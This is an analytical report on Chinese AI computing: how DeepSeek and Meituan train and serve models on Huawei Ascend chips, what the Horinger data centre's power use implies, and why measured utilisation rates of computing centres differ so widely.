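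In September 2026 DeepSeek changed the division of work again with V4.1-Flash, the model it now serves on Huawei's chips. The first 20 of its 40 layers process the prompt and prepare the cache that the last 20 use, so most prompt tokens can skip most of the work in the second half. The model therefore uses 8 billion parameters per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Layers also share parts of the cache, and the model stores most of the cache in 4-bit form.

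### Training on Ascend chips

A design that saves arithmetic on Nvidia's chips can run badly on others. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes further training of V4-Pro on Huawei's CloudMatrix 384. With the published open-source method, the chips ran at only 11.67 per cent of their peak arithmetic speed.

Selective attention, in which V4 picks out relevant cache entries, was one of the main causes. It took up about a quarter of the chips' computing time, more than the main matrix multiplications combined. Those multiplications suit the 910C and kept its matrix unit more than 90 per cent busy. During selective attention, the arithmetic units were mostly idle while the chip collected scattered data.

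Communication used another 52 per cent of the chips' total time. Traffic between experts, which the supernode's network handles well, accounted for only about 8 percentage points of that. Most of the rest went to combining results among chips that shared a layer or held copies of the model, and to passing data between stages.

The team split the model across the chips differently, coordinated the chips better with the CPUs and rewrote the slowest operations, partly with the help of an AI agent. The same chips could then do 2.93 times as much work. This raised them to 34.22 per cent of their peak performance, still below the 40 to 50 per cent that CAICT considers fairly good.

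Training a model from scratch takes far longer and gives the hardware more chances to fail. Meituan, best known for food delivery, trained LongCat-2.0 from scratch and released it on 30 June 2026. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion per token. Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips*, compares its size to that of DeepSeek's flagship.

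Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the model's official description, says the company trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens without once having to go back to an earlier saved version. The description mentions only "AI ASIC superpods" and doesn't name the chip. 数智前线's *美团跑通国产算力万亿模型，探索始于2023年* (2026), a Chinese trade report, says Meituan used more than 50,000 Huawei Ascend chips and that training took a little over a month.

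Hardware faults and communication errors were a serious problem in LongCat-2.0's training run. *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026) reports that Meituan's engineers cut the average daily failure rate by more than 70 per cent and raised the share of peak performance achieved by a factor of 1.5. It gives no baseline for either figure, so they don't show how often the cluster failed or how efficiently it ran. *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* (xyzlabs) cites another article for a share of more than 30 per cent of peak.

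That share is hard to reconcile with Meituan's other figures. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so LongCat-2.0 needs about 290 billion operations per token. 杨 reports a steady speed of more than a trillion tokens a day, which is consistent with training on 35 trillion tokens in a little over a month. At a trillion tokens a day, the cluster did about 3.3 EFLOPS of useful arithmetic, or 67 trillion operations a second for each of 50,000 chips. That is about 9 per cent of the 910C's 16-bit peak, or about 13 per cent of the slower Ascend 950's.

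The 30 per cent figure could still be right if the chips were much weaker than the 910C, or if only part of the cluster worked on the model at any time. Otherwise, Meituan used a very large number of chips inefficiently to complete the run. About 8,400 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak could have done the same arithmetic in the same time.

Meituan also adapted LongCat-2.0 to its chips. The model selects cache entries partly in continuous blocks, so the chip spends less time collecting scattered data, which also slowed V4-Pro in Shenzhen. It also does less arithmetic on easy tokens, using between 33 and 56 billion parameters per token. In Meituan's comparison on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, LongCat-2.0 scored 59.5, compared with 58.6 for GPT-5.5 and 69.2 for Claude Opus 4.8.

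### Serving users on Ascend chips

On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on Ascend chips, TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The company said the system was already handling large-scale user traffic. In a statement reproduced in 钛媒体's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*, it also said the system's speed and economics were in the world's top tier.

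凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) lists the measurements, which come from the Ascend 950DT:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average prompt length | 98,440 tokens |
| Share of prompt tokens already in the cache | 97.2% |
| Median time to the first token | 277 milliseconds |
| Output speed for one user | 137.9 tokens per second |
| Prefill per card, new tokens only | 26,030 tokens per second |
| Prefill per card, including cached tokens | 929,600 tokens per second |
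| Revenue per card-hour at off-peak prices | 117.9 yuan |

The very high prefill figure depends on the cache. On average, only about 2,760 tokens in each prompt are new, and one card can process those in roughly a tenth of a second. An entirely new prompt of the same total length would take almost four seconds. High reuse is normal for AI agents, which repeatedly send the same growing conversation back to the model, but other services might reuse much less.

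凤凰网科技's headline also describes the 138 tokens a second as the output of a single card, but the article gives it as the speed for one user, and a card normally serves many users at once. DeepSeek's figures don't include each card's total decode output, so they can't show whether the 950DT does more work per chip than the 910C did in Huawei's tests. They also don't include the number of cards DeepSeek uses or the share of its traffic those cards carry.

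The results are still some of the best evidence that Chinese chips can run a commercial service well, because they come from real users and the delays are short. The revenue figure is less informative because it depends on DeepSeek's prices and doesn't subtract the cost of the chips, electricity or staff.

### How far behind is Huawei's software?

Developers on Nvidia chips can use CUDA and a large collection of ready-made, well-tuned operations, while those who move to Ascend often have to write their own. 数智前线 reports that Meituan began working on Chinese chips in 2023 and rewrote many basic operations so that they were more accurate and gave identical results each time. Its engineers also had to work with less memory, and slower memory, than they were used to.

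The speech-recognition company iFlytek needed even more help. Starting in 2023, Huawei sent several hundred people to work on iFlytek's models, and at the peak more than 1,000 engineers were working together at iFlytek's headquarters in Hefei. Much of the cost of this engineering work is the same whether a company has 1,000 chips or 50,000, so large companies can justify it more easily.

Other developers still use different chips for training and inference. DeepSeek reportedly trained V4 on Nvidia's chips and adapted it to Ascend for inference. A large internet company told 数智前线 that it had used chips from Cambricon, another Chinese designer, for inference but not to train large models. Baidu, by contrast, trained Ernie 5.1 on its own Kunlun chips.

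In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Shan and Patel (2026) argue that Huawei's software is already mature. On 30 September, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its programming tools, including libraries for matrix multiplication, attention and communication between a model's experts. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027, because Huawei needs a leading developer to prove its chips and DeepSeek can't buy enough computing elsewhere.

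Epoch AI, by contrast, considers Nvidia's software more mature. The disagreement may partly reflect differences between users. DeepSeek has the engineers to get good results from Ascend, but the Shenzhen team started at less than 12 per cent of peak with a public recipe. That team used an older chip and published its results in July, before DeepSeek released its tools. If those tools work well for other companies, the next team may have less of the work to repeat. The tools will probably help most with models that resemble DeepSeek's own.

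Software can't remove differences between chips. Shan and Patel report that only some of Huawei's logic dies and memory stacks meet the intended specification. Huawei sells the rest in weaker versions of the Ascend 950, pairing slower memory with slower logic. This gets more usable chips from scarce parts, but a program tuned for one version may run worse on another.

### Can U.S. developers use the same savings?

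Developers outside China can use most of these techniques. DeepSeek published V4's design and parameters, and Nvidia promotes the model's lower memory and arithmetic needs to customers who run it on Nvidia chips. V4 also runs on vLLM, model-serving software that anyone can download. Chip sharing has spread beyond China too. *Prism* (Yu, Qiao and colleagues) describes another system for running several models on the same chips, developed by researchers at U.S. universities, Intel, ByteDance, Alibaba and elsewhere.

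An efficiency technique that every country adopts doesn't change the ratio of computing power between them. If one country has ten times as much computing power as another and both learn to get four times as much from it, the first still has ten times as much. The smaller country can serve four times as many users or train models it could not train before, which may be enough for many commercial and government purposes. But the larger one can use the same gain to train bigger models and run more experiments.

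Adapting programs to Ascend is different, because it removes a disadvantage that Nvidia's customers mostly don't have. The Shenzhen team narrowed the gap with a well-run Nvidia cluster of the same peak speed when it nearly tripled its chips' output. But most of that gain can't be repeated. Raising output from 34 per cent of peak to 45 per cent, the middle of CAICT's "fairly good" range, would add only another third.

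Chinese developers also can't copy all of U.S. companies' methods in return, because the leading ones publish much less about how they build their models. *DeepSeek-V4* estimates that V4-Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, was about three to six months behind the best models in reasoning, despite its efficient design.

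## How much electricity does this take?

China's computing centres used 170 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity in 2025, or 1.6 per cent of national consumption. 廖 (2026), in *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时*, reports that the National Energy Administration expects them to use about 800 billion kWh in 2030, around 6 per cent of the national total. That would raise their average demand from about 19 gigawatts to about 91.

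Computing centres do not necessarily do AI work. The government's power-system plan for 2026–30, *新型电力系统建设“十五五”规划*, puts AI, general-purpose and supercomputing facilities in the same category. Zhangjiakou, the data-centre cluster north-west of Beijing, has 53 computing centres. Its data industry used 9.5 billion kWh in 2025, up by more than half from the year before. An operator there told Beijing Daily (2026) that it mainly serves big internet companies, whose apps are used for shopping and live video.

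Electricity use by computing centres grew by 18.1 per cent in 2025, compared with 5.2 per cent for all electricity use, according to the state broadcaster CCTV's *迎峰度夏一线调查* (2026). In the eight national hubs, it grew by 39.5 per cent a year over three years. In the Inner Mongolia hub, it grew by 66.5 per cent a year, People's Daily (2026) reported, enough to more than quadruple in that time. To reach 800 billion kWh, the national total would have to grow by about 36 per cent a year, twice as fast as in 2025.

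Outside forecasts for 2030 vary widely. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects 774 billion kWh, up from the 479 billion it expected a year earlier, according to TechRadar's *China's data centres will reportedly use more power than South Korea*. In *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*, the consultancy Rystad Energy forecasts 289 billion. It counted only projects that companies had already announced, which would bring total capacity to 60 gigawatts. Data centres with 60 gigawatts of capacity would use about 525 billion kWh if they ran at full load all year, or 735 billion if cooling added 40 per cent. The official forecast therefore depends on many projects that nobody has announced.

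### Estimating Horinger's power from space

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows how much electricity a large group of Chinese AI chips needs. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the data centre's size for Epoch AI, mainly from satellite images of its cooling equipment.

Almost all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment limits how much computing it can hold. Epoch AI built a model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It estimates how much heat a unit can remove from the type of equipment, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up. Epoch AI's *Methodology* then gives this formula:

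IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to servers, storage and network equipment. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting.

The campus has three zones. Cottier and Bye excluded the northern one because its buildings have too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. The other two zones contain four finished buildings with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power. Three of these buildings seem to be operating. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower, and another shows coloured traces around the fans, which indicate that they were turning.

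Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's current IT power at 170 megawatts. That is less than 286 megawatts because the fourth building probably won't open until late December and reportedly only about 76 per cent of the racks in the surrounding district are occupied.

Satellite images can't show which chips a building contains, so Cottier and Bye assumed that each building holds the Ascend chips Huawei was selling about four months before the building opened. They estimated a total of about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, at roughly 1.5 kilowatts of IT power per chip. Together, these chips are equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

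The range is wide because the uncertainty in several steps compounds. Epoch AI expects its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time, and the choice of chips adds more uncertainty. The central estimate is at least plausible, since it would require only about 11 per cent of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026.

Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, but probably not the largest. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) puts the data-centre company VNET's site in Ulanqab at 108,000 H100-equivalents. That estimate was 123,000 before two revisions in early December.

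### Horinger and Colossus 2

The world's largest AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceX's AI business. In their November comparison, Cottier and Bye gave Horinger about 7 per cent of its computing capacity. On 27 November Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 by about a third, which lowered Horinger's share to 5.5 per cent:

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Horinger relative to Colossus 2 |
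|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | 81,000 | 1,475,000 | 5.5% |
| IT power (megawatts) | 170 | 1,246 | 14% |
| IT power per H100-equivalent (kilowatts) | 2.1 | 0.84 | 2.5 times |
| Estimated capital cost | $6.4 billion | $47.2 billion | 14% |

Horinger needs two and a half times as much electricity as Colossus 2 for the same peak arithmetic. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 similarly needs 2.3 times as much as Nvidia's GB200 rack. If Horinger had Colossus 2's chips, its 170 megawatts could support about 200,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000.

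The power needed per H100-equivalent may rise before it falls. Epoch AI expects another building to open in early 2028 with Ascend 950DTs, adding about 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 megawatts, or more than 3.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The H100-equivalent measure leaves out the 950DT's faster memory, which should make up some of the difference in decode. The ratio is rough because Epoch AI estimated the building's power and chip count partly from separate evidence.

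Officials counted 788 EFLOPS of AI computing in China in June 2025, equal to about 800,000 H100s. If every chip had been as inefficient as those now at Horinger and had run at full load, with 40 per cent more power for cooling and other overheads, the total would have been about 20 billion kWh a year. This is only 12 per cent of what all China's computing centres used in 2025, so ordinary computing must have used most of the electricity.

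The same method gives a total well below the official forecast of 800 billion kWh a year. The industry ministry's 2030 target of 9,800 EFLOPS would take about 255 billion kWh a year at Horinger's current ratio of electricity use to capacity, or about 440 billion at the 950DT building's. Adding 150 billion for today's ordinary computing brings the total to between 405 and 590 billion. Officials may expect ordinary computing to grow a lot too, or AI capacity to exceed the ministry's target. The capacity count may also leave out machines whose electricity use is in the official total.

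### Why cheap power makes inefficient chips tolerable

Green electricity in Inner Mongolia costs about 0.35 yuan per kWh, according to Xinhua. At full load, Horinger's annual bill would be:

170,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × 0.35 yuan = about 520 million yuan, or $77 million

This figure excludes cooling. For data centres not run by the largest cloud companies, Epoch AI usually assumes that the whole facility's peak power is 1.4 times that of its IT equipment. Applying that ratio all year would raise the bill to about 730 million yuan, or $108 million. The real figure is probably lower, because Inner Mongolia's climate allows natural cooling for nearly ten months a year.

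The site's estimated capital cost of $6.4 billion, spread over five years, comes to about $1.3 billion a year. Electricity for the servers adds only 6 per cent to that, or about 8 per cent with cooling.

Epoch AI doesn't know what Huawei paid. It assumes that every AI data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. For Horinger, the servers and networks would cost about $4.4 billion. But 105,000 Ascend 910Cs would fill about 273 CloudMatrix 384 machines, which would cost only $2.2 billion at the reported price of roughly $8 million each. The whole site would then cost about $4.2 billion, and electricity, including cooling, would add about 13 per cent to the annual capital cost, still far less than the cost of the equipment.

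The credit-rating agency 大公国际 cites a very different figure for electricity's share of a data centre's operating costs, 60 to 70 per cent. Both figures can be right if operating costs exclude the purchase of chips and buildings. Electricity is also a much larger share of costs for a landlord who rents space to customers with their own servers than for a company that buys accelerators.

If Horinger's chips were as efficient as those in Colossus 2, the same computing capacity would need about 68 megawatts. The extra 102 megawatts cost about 310 million yuan ($46 million) a year, before any local discounts for Chinese chips. A company that can't buy enough Nvidia hardware might easily accept that cost to get the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. Even if electricity cost 1 yuan per kWh, the inefficiency would cost about $130 million a year, a tenth of the estimated capital cost.

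A chip's energy efficiency matters more when a site can't get enough power at any price. A company with a fixed 170-megawatt connection would lose more than half its potential computing by filling the site with Ascend 910Cs. U.S. developers are more likely to face this limit. To power Colossus 2 quickly, its owner installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026).

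Once a company owns a chip, the purchase price no longer affects whether the chip is worth running. A 910C at Horinger uses about 0.75 yuan of electricity an hour, including cooling, so it is worth running for any customer who pays enough to cover that and the other running costs. Its owner should replace it before it stops covering those costs if a better chip could use the same space and power connection.

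### Moving computing to the power

Chinese officials call their main response "computing-electricity coordination". Planners place data centres near wind and solar farms, require the centres to use more renewable power, and try to shift computing to times when electricity is plentiful.

China's July 2026 renewable-energy plan was the first to require new data centres to be planned together with renewable projects, according to DIGITIMES's *China folds data centers into 15th Five-Year renewable energy plan* (2026). Huanqiu (2026) reported that a 500-megawatt solar plant began supplying data centres directly in Zhongwei, the data-centre cluster in Ningxia, on 2 May 2026. The plant supplies nothing at night. If its output over the year averages a fifth of its peak, it will supply about 100 megawatts on average, less than Horinger's servers can use.

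Data centres built near renewable plants can use electricity that would otherwise be wasted. Chinese wind farms sold or used 94.3 per cent of the power they could have generated in 2025, down from 95.9 per cent in 2024, according to 大公国际. For solar, the share fell from 96.8 to 94.8 per cent.

The central government has also firmed up its goal for new data centres in the hubs to use 80 per cent green electricity. 大公国际 notes that policymakers have changed the wording from "strive for" to "ensure". New centres in Horinger and Qingyang already exceed 80 per cent, according to the National Energy Administration.

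Operators can meet the 80 per cent quota by buying green electricity from other provinces or connecting directly to a renewable plant. A plan that four agencies issued in May also lets them raise their share by buying certificates, 王林 (2026) reported. Each certificate represents a quantity of renewable electricity that a plant has generated. A centre could therefore meet its yearly quota and still run partly on coal on a windless night.

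Changing when chips run is harder. In Qinghai, a western province rich in solar and hydropower, a coordination platform lets computing centres shift their electricity use to times when renewable output is highest. Electricity prices in Shandong and Sichuan have turned negative on some sunny or windy afternoons, according to Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026). A company could save money by delaying an overnight training run until such a period, but a chatbot has to answer its users immediately.

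In the biggest test so far, 11 computing centres in northern Hebei freed more than 100 megawatts within about 10 minutes during an evening peak in August 2026. Ding Cong, an engineer at a Shanghai design institute, told Yicai Global that this was China's first coordinated adjustment of computing and the grid on that scale. In September, two data centres in Wuhan offered 15 megawatts of flexible demand through a virtual power plant, which combines many small sources of supply and demand so that the grid can use them like one plant.

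The August test showed that several centres can respond together fast enough to help the grid, but the test was small. Zhangjiakou's data industry used an average of about 1,100 megawatts in 2025, and national demand reached a record 1.518 million megawatts in July 2026.

Pausing work can also conflict with the aim of getting more from scarce chips. Stopping Horinger for an hour would save about $9,000 of electricity, excluding cooling, but the idle buildings and equipment would cost about $146,000, based on Epoch AI's cost estimate. A fully booked centre would have a reason to stop only if the grid paid many times the normal electricity price. A centre with spare hours could run the same job later and lose almost nothing, so the least busy centres are the best candidates for pausing.

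中国证券报 (2026) reported in July that most AI clusters still run without adjusting their electricity use to the grid. The rules for joining electricity markets and earning money for flexibility are incomplete. Computing investors, renewable energy companies and grid operators have no standard way to share the costs and savings. Many companies are waiting for clearer terms before they invest heavily.

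### Grid connections and stability

China as a whole has enough generating capacity for its computing centres today. Its power plants had a capacity of 4.01 million megawatts at the end of May, nearly 30 per cent of the world total, according to Alwihda Info's *China Advances Coordinated Development of Computing Power and Electricity Amid AI Boom* (2026). An energy official told CCTV that air conditioning caused most of the growth in demand in summer 2026 and that computing had little effect on the overall balance of supply and demand. A few provinces could still run short in extreme heat and need power from their neighbours.

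The shortage is more likely to be in local grid connections. Wang Zesen of the grid company's research institute in northern Hebei told Yicai Global that data centres already use more than 10 per cent of the region's electricity, and that connecting one to a substation at 220 kilovolts or above takes three to five years "even in the fastest case". Huawei's first building at Horinger took about 20 months from land clearing to operation. A company could therefore finish a data centre and install its chips well before the grid could power them.

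Grid companies are trying to build ahead of demand. Hebei Daily (2026) reported that the northern Hebei operator has planned more than 20 projects at 220 kilovolts or above, including dedicated lines from wind and solar bases to computing centres in Zhangjiakou and Langfang. In Guangdong's Shaoguan cluster, workers were trying to finish a 220-kilovolt substation four months early so that new racks would not have to wait for power.

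Grid spending is modest compared with the cost of computing. 王, 许 and 刘 (2026) report that Guangdong's grid company spent more than 650 million yuan on three substations to serve 22 computing projects in Shaoguan. Another figure, 1.7 billion yuan, covers backup connections that keep centres running if one line or substation fails. Even if the two amounts don't overlap, they total only about 4 per cent of the more than 60 billion yuan that the computing projects should attract.

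AI centres are also hard for the grid to supply. The power that chips draw during inference can change within milliseconds, while wind and solar output varies with the weather. Data centres and renewable plants both connect through power electronics, and large numbers of these devices can make the grid less stable. The centres need a very steady supply, because small changes in voltage or frequency can damage equipment or corrupt data.

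Grid operators can measure a centre's electricity use but can't see which jobs it is running, so they don't know how much of its demand could safely stop. In northern Hebei the operator has built a platform that analyses the electricity use of 117 computing centres, and the May plan encourages centres to install batteries that help steady the grid's voltage and frequency. Neither measure lets operators see which customers' jobs can wait, and Yicai Global reports that grid companies, regulators and investors haven't yet agreed how to share that information.

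### Coal and water

Using more electricity raises emissions whenever fossil fuels generate part of it. Non-fossil sources made up 61.7 per cent of China's generating capacity in 2025 but produced only 42.3 per cent of its electricity, according to the power-system plan. The shares differ because wind and solar farms usually run below their peak output. The plan sets a target of 50 per cent non-fossil generation in 2030 and retains coal plants as a backup to keep supply reliable.

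人民日报 (2025) cited a forecast that data centres would use more than 400 billion kWh in 2030 and could emit more than 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide if they did not use more renewable power. That is about half a kilogram per kWh. At that rate, the newer forecast of 800 billion kWh would mean about 400 million tonnes. The total should be lower if the grid gets cleaner and centres meet their renewable quotas.

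At the same rate, the extra 102 megawatts Horinger needs because its chips are less efficient would cause about 450,000 tonnes of emissions a year if the power came from the ordinary grid. The extra emissions would be close to zero if the power came from wind and solar that nobody else could use. If Horinger bought renewable power that another customer would have used, coal plants might have to supply that customer.

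*4 trends to better understand China’s data centers and their electricity demand* (Tang, 2026) describes a Greenpeace study of 25 Chinese technology companies. Most published energy and emissions figures only for the whole company, so the researchers couldn't work out the figures for data centres. Many of the companies were increasing both the amount and the share of renewable electricity they used.

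Tian Lei of the NDRC's Energy Research Institute told People's Daily that cooling systems use more than a fifth of a computing centre's electricity on average. Cooling can also require a lot of water. In a 2024 action plan on green data centres, the government set a target for the national ratio of total electricity to IT electricity to average less than 1.5 by the end of 2025. It also called for stricter energy and water standards for new projects.

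Horinger's buildings use both evaporative cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. Evaporating a litre of water removes about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat. If the towers removed all the heat from 170 megawatts of servers, they would evaporate about 6,000 cubic metres of water a day. The chillers and cold weather should reduce that considerably, but even part of it is a significant demand in a dry region. Air-cooled equipment, which Colossus 2 uses, needs much less water but generally more electricity.

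## How much capacity stands idle, and who pays for it?

An idle accelerator uses little electricity, but its owner still has to pay for the chip, the building and the grid connection. Estimates of how much Chinese capacity is idle range from almost none at Alibaba to 80 per cent across data centres of every kind. Much of the disagreement arises because people count different things as use.

### One site, six utilisation rates

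Zheng Zheng, the Shanghai network manager, wants the industry to report how many chips are in racks, how many have a customer and how many are doing useful work, according to Yicai Global. Guancha also lists the share of machines switched on, the share of training output left after delays and breakdowns, and the share of capacity that brings in money.

A hypothetical centre with room for 10,000 cards could have all of these rates at once:

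| Measure | What it compares | At this centre | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks filled | Cards installed, out of those planned | 8,000 of 10,000 | 80% |
| Machines switched on | Cards with power, out of those installed | 7,200 of 8,000 | 90% |
| Chips allocated | Cards assigned to a user, out of those switched on | 5,400 of 7,200 | 75% |
| Capacity sold | Cards someone pays for, out of those switched on | 3,600 of 7,200 | 50% |
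| Chips busy | Hours with a job running, out of all hours on allocated cards | Equal to 2,160 cards running non-stop | 40% |
| Useful training output | Arithmetic that goes into the model, out of the peak while running | Equal to 756 cards at peak speed | 35% |

The centre's manager could accurately advertise a utilisation rate of 90 per cent, and a critic could just as accurately report 27 per cent by dividing the 2,160 busy cards by the 8,000 installed.

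Real centres show similar gaps. Guo Jin (2026), of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, reports in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* that clusters of 10,000 cards or more have generally filled over 70 per cent of their racks but use their servers only 25 to 40 per cent of the time.

Alibaba says almost none of its cloud's cards are idle, which is most plausible if "idle" means unallocated. In its own study of rarely used models, the company found thousands of cards that were allocated but mostly waiting for requests. It has since begun to share cards among such models.

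### Where the 37, 30 and 80 per cent figures come from

The most specific figure comes from CAICT, which counted 1.4 billion card-hours used out of 3.8 billion supplied in 2025, or 36.8 per cent. One card running all year provides 8,760 hours, so the supply equals only about 434,000 cards and the use about 160,000.

China has many more accelerators than CAICT's figure of 434,000. ChinaTalk's estimates for Nvidia's H20 and Alibaba's T-Head cards alone add up to nearly 2 million. Official AI computing capacity was 1,590 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), a trade-promotion body's summary of a government report. If 434,000 cards provided all of that capacity, each would have to be 3.7 times as fast as an H100. CAICT may have counted slower cards as fractions of a standard card, but even 434,000 H100s would be about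 a quarter of the 1.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates were inside China.

The count therefore covers a minority of China's chips, most likely those that owners offer for rent. Large internet companies train their own models on their clusters and sell inference to outsiders, usually by the token, so their chips would not normally appear in a count of card-hours for rent. 赛格大道 and Huxiu quote the figure without explaining its scope. Guo and the state newspaper Economic Daily, in *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (2026), treat 36.8 per cent as the rate for the whole country.

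This could be badly wrong. For example, if the chips CAICT counted were a quarter of the total and the others were in use 80 per cent of the time, the national rate would be about 69 per cent.

The research institute of Inspur, a Chinese server maker, estimates that AI computing centres use about 30 per cent of their capacity on average. The articles that quote this estimate don't explain how it was made or which centres it covers. Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud says the average is below 30 per cent. Huxiu treats CAICT, Inspur and Tencent as independent sources that confirm one another.

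Zhang's and CAICT's figures agree less closely than they appear to, because Zhang's combines chips' running hours with their speed, while CAICT's covers only hours. If CAICT's 36.8 per cent and Zhang's speed coefficient of 0.6 applied to the same chips, the chips' useful output would be 22 per cent of nominal capacity.

*Beyond the Benchmarks*, a report by the U.S. bank JPMorgan, quoted an estimate that up to 80 per cent of China's data centres might be idle. Guancha objects that this estimate mixes AI computing centres with ordinary hosting, cloud services and supercomputers.

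Electricity use gives another reason to doubt that 80 per cent of China's data-centre capacity stands empty. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), a SemiAnalysis study of more than 1,000 sites, puts that capacity at just over 24 gigawatts. If 80 per cent of it were empty, the rest could use at most about 59 billion kWh a year, including 40 per cent extra for cooling. China's computing centres used 170 billion kWh in 2025. This check is rough because published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15, but capacity would have to be almost three times SemiAnalysis's estimate for 80 per cent vacancy to be consistent with that electricity use.

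### Are the empty buildings just old ones?

Everlyn and colleagues accept that vacancy is high and that developers compete hard on price, but they call the assumption that China's data centres are empty "lazy". They trace the vacancy largely to how the industry grew. Chinese developers first built for retail customers, who rent small amounts of space, while U.S. developers were already building huge campuses for a few very large tenants. An AI company that needs 100 megawatts in one place can't use empty racks scattered across dozens of older buildings.

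New AI sites, by contrast, fill quickly. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of the data-centre capacity that developers have delivered in China. GDS and VNET, two large landlords, signed orders for 1.3 gigawatts from large customers in the first half of 2026, equal to about 5 per cent of national capacity. A cluster of about 100,000 cards ran at full load in its first week, according to *首周全负载运行* in Securities Times, though a week is too short to show lasting demand.

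This explanation works well for ordinary data centres and for sites that private companies leased in advance, but less well for AI centres that local governments built recently. 赛格大道 describes a western computing park that used less than half of its capacity over a year. The park's new hall, built for 100,000 Chinese cards, had less than 20 per cent of its racks filled. CAICT also found that use varies widely among AI centres and singled out those led by local governments and state companies.

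SemiAnalysis, which sells its data on Chinese data centres, tracks buildings and leases. It counts a building as full once a tenant takes the space, even if the tenant's chips are busy only a third of the time. Guo similarly confuses leasing with use by comparing China's 36.8 per cent, which measures hours of use, with North America's vacancy rate of about 1 per cent, which measures unrented space. U.S. utilisation could be much lower than the 99 per cent that this vacancy rate implies.

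### Why customers wait while chips sit idle

On 19 July 2026 the Beijing developer Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions to its Kimi service. Demand for its new K3 model had nearly reached its clusters' capacity, so the company reserved its computing for existing subscribers, according to 吕 (2026) in *WAIC观察｜模型越大算力越紧，国产AI集体死磕“利用率”*.

Few of the idle chips could have helped. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the brokerage Huatai Securities says the recommended setup is a supernode of at least 64 accelerators. A local centre with 500 older cards in ordinary eight-card servers doesn't have such a system. Even a centre with enough suitable chips would need engineers who could get K3 running on them.

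How busy a centre is also depends on its make of chip. Guo reports that centres with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips are nearly full, with their new capacity already booked, while most centres with lesser-known Chinese chips have little work. Buyers avoid those chips because they come with few software tools and little support, and because a company that moves its model to one risks losing months of work. If Guo is right, customers would hesitate to use much of the idle capacity even at a large discount.

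Small clusters are a problem mainly for training. CAICT says that training a large general model from scratch takes a cluster of about 10,000 high-end cards and at least 1 EFLOPS of computing power, but that centres a tenth that size can run inference or adapt smaller models. Many small centres could therefore be useful if they can attract customers and run a service around the clock.

Officials planned many centres in 2023 and 2024, expecting developers to need enormous amounts of training. Since then, more companies have decided to use or adapt existing models instead of training their own. Guo says training now accounts for only about a quarter of AI computing, and that a centre usually takes two to three years to build. A project approved in 2023 could therefore open in 2026 with the wrong layout and no customers. Everlyn and colleagues say Chinese builders routinely deliver 100-megawatt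 facilities in less than 12 months, so slow planning and financing may be as much to blame as construction.

Location also keeps supply and demand apart. Guo gives these shares for June 2026, using official figures for capacity and market estimates for demand:

| Region | Share of AI computing capacity | Share of demand |
|---|---|---|
| East | 55.9% | 74% |
| Centre | 10.6% | 12% |
| West | 32.6% | 11% |
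| North-east | 0.9% | 3% |

If total demand equalled total capacity and no work could move between regions, about 22 per cent of the country's capacity would be idle, all of it in the west. That is much less than the 63 per cent of card-hours that went unused in CAICT's count, so distance can't be the main cause of the idle time unless most of the chips in that count are in western China.

Guo blames network delay for keeping computing work out of western China, and says a signal from some regions takes 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai. A delay that long suggests poor connections more than distance. It would rule out uses such as controlling vehicles, but not most chatbots.

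Daily peaks in demand leave chips idle even at well-run centres. An inference service that needs 1,000 cards for eight hours a day and 200 for the other 16 would have to keep all 1,000, but would use only 47 per cent of them on average. The owner could rent out the spare cards at night, but Zheng says the market has no time-of-use pricing to encourage customers to shift their work. Economic Daily recommends introducing it, along with small packages of computing time for research teams and small companies.

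Some centres are idle because their staff can't run them well. Economic Daily describes projects whose teams didn't know the chips' basic software, and says use rose above 80 per cent after the manufacturer sent engineers to tune the systems. It doesn't name the projects or say how it measured use. Guo similarly criticises local governments that build a hall and wait for tenants, as a property developer would, even though customers increasingly want to pay for a finished task.

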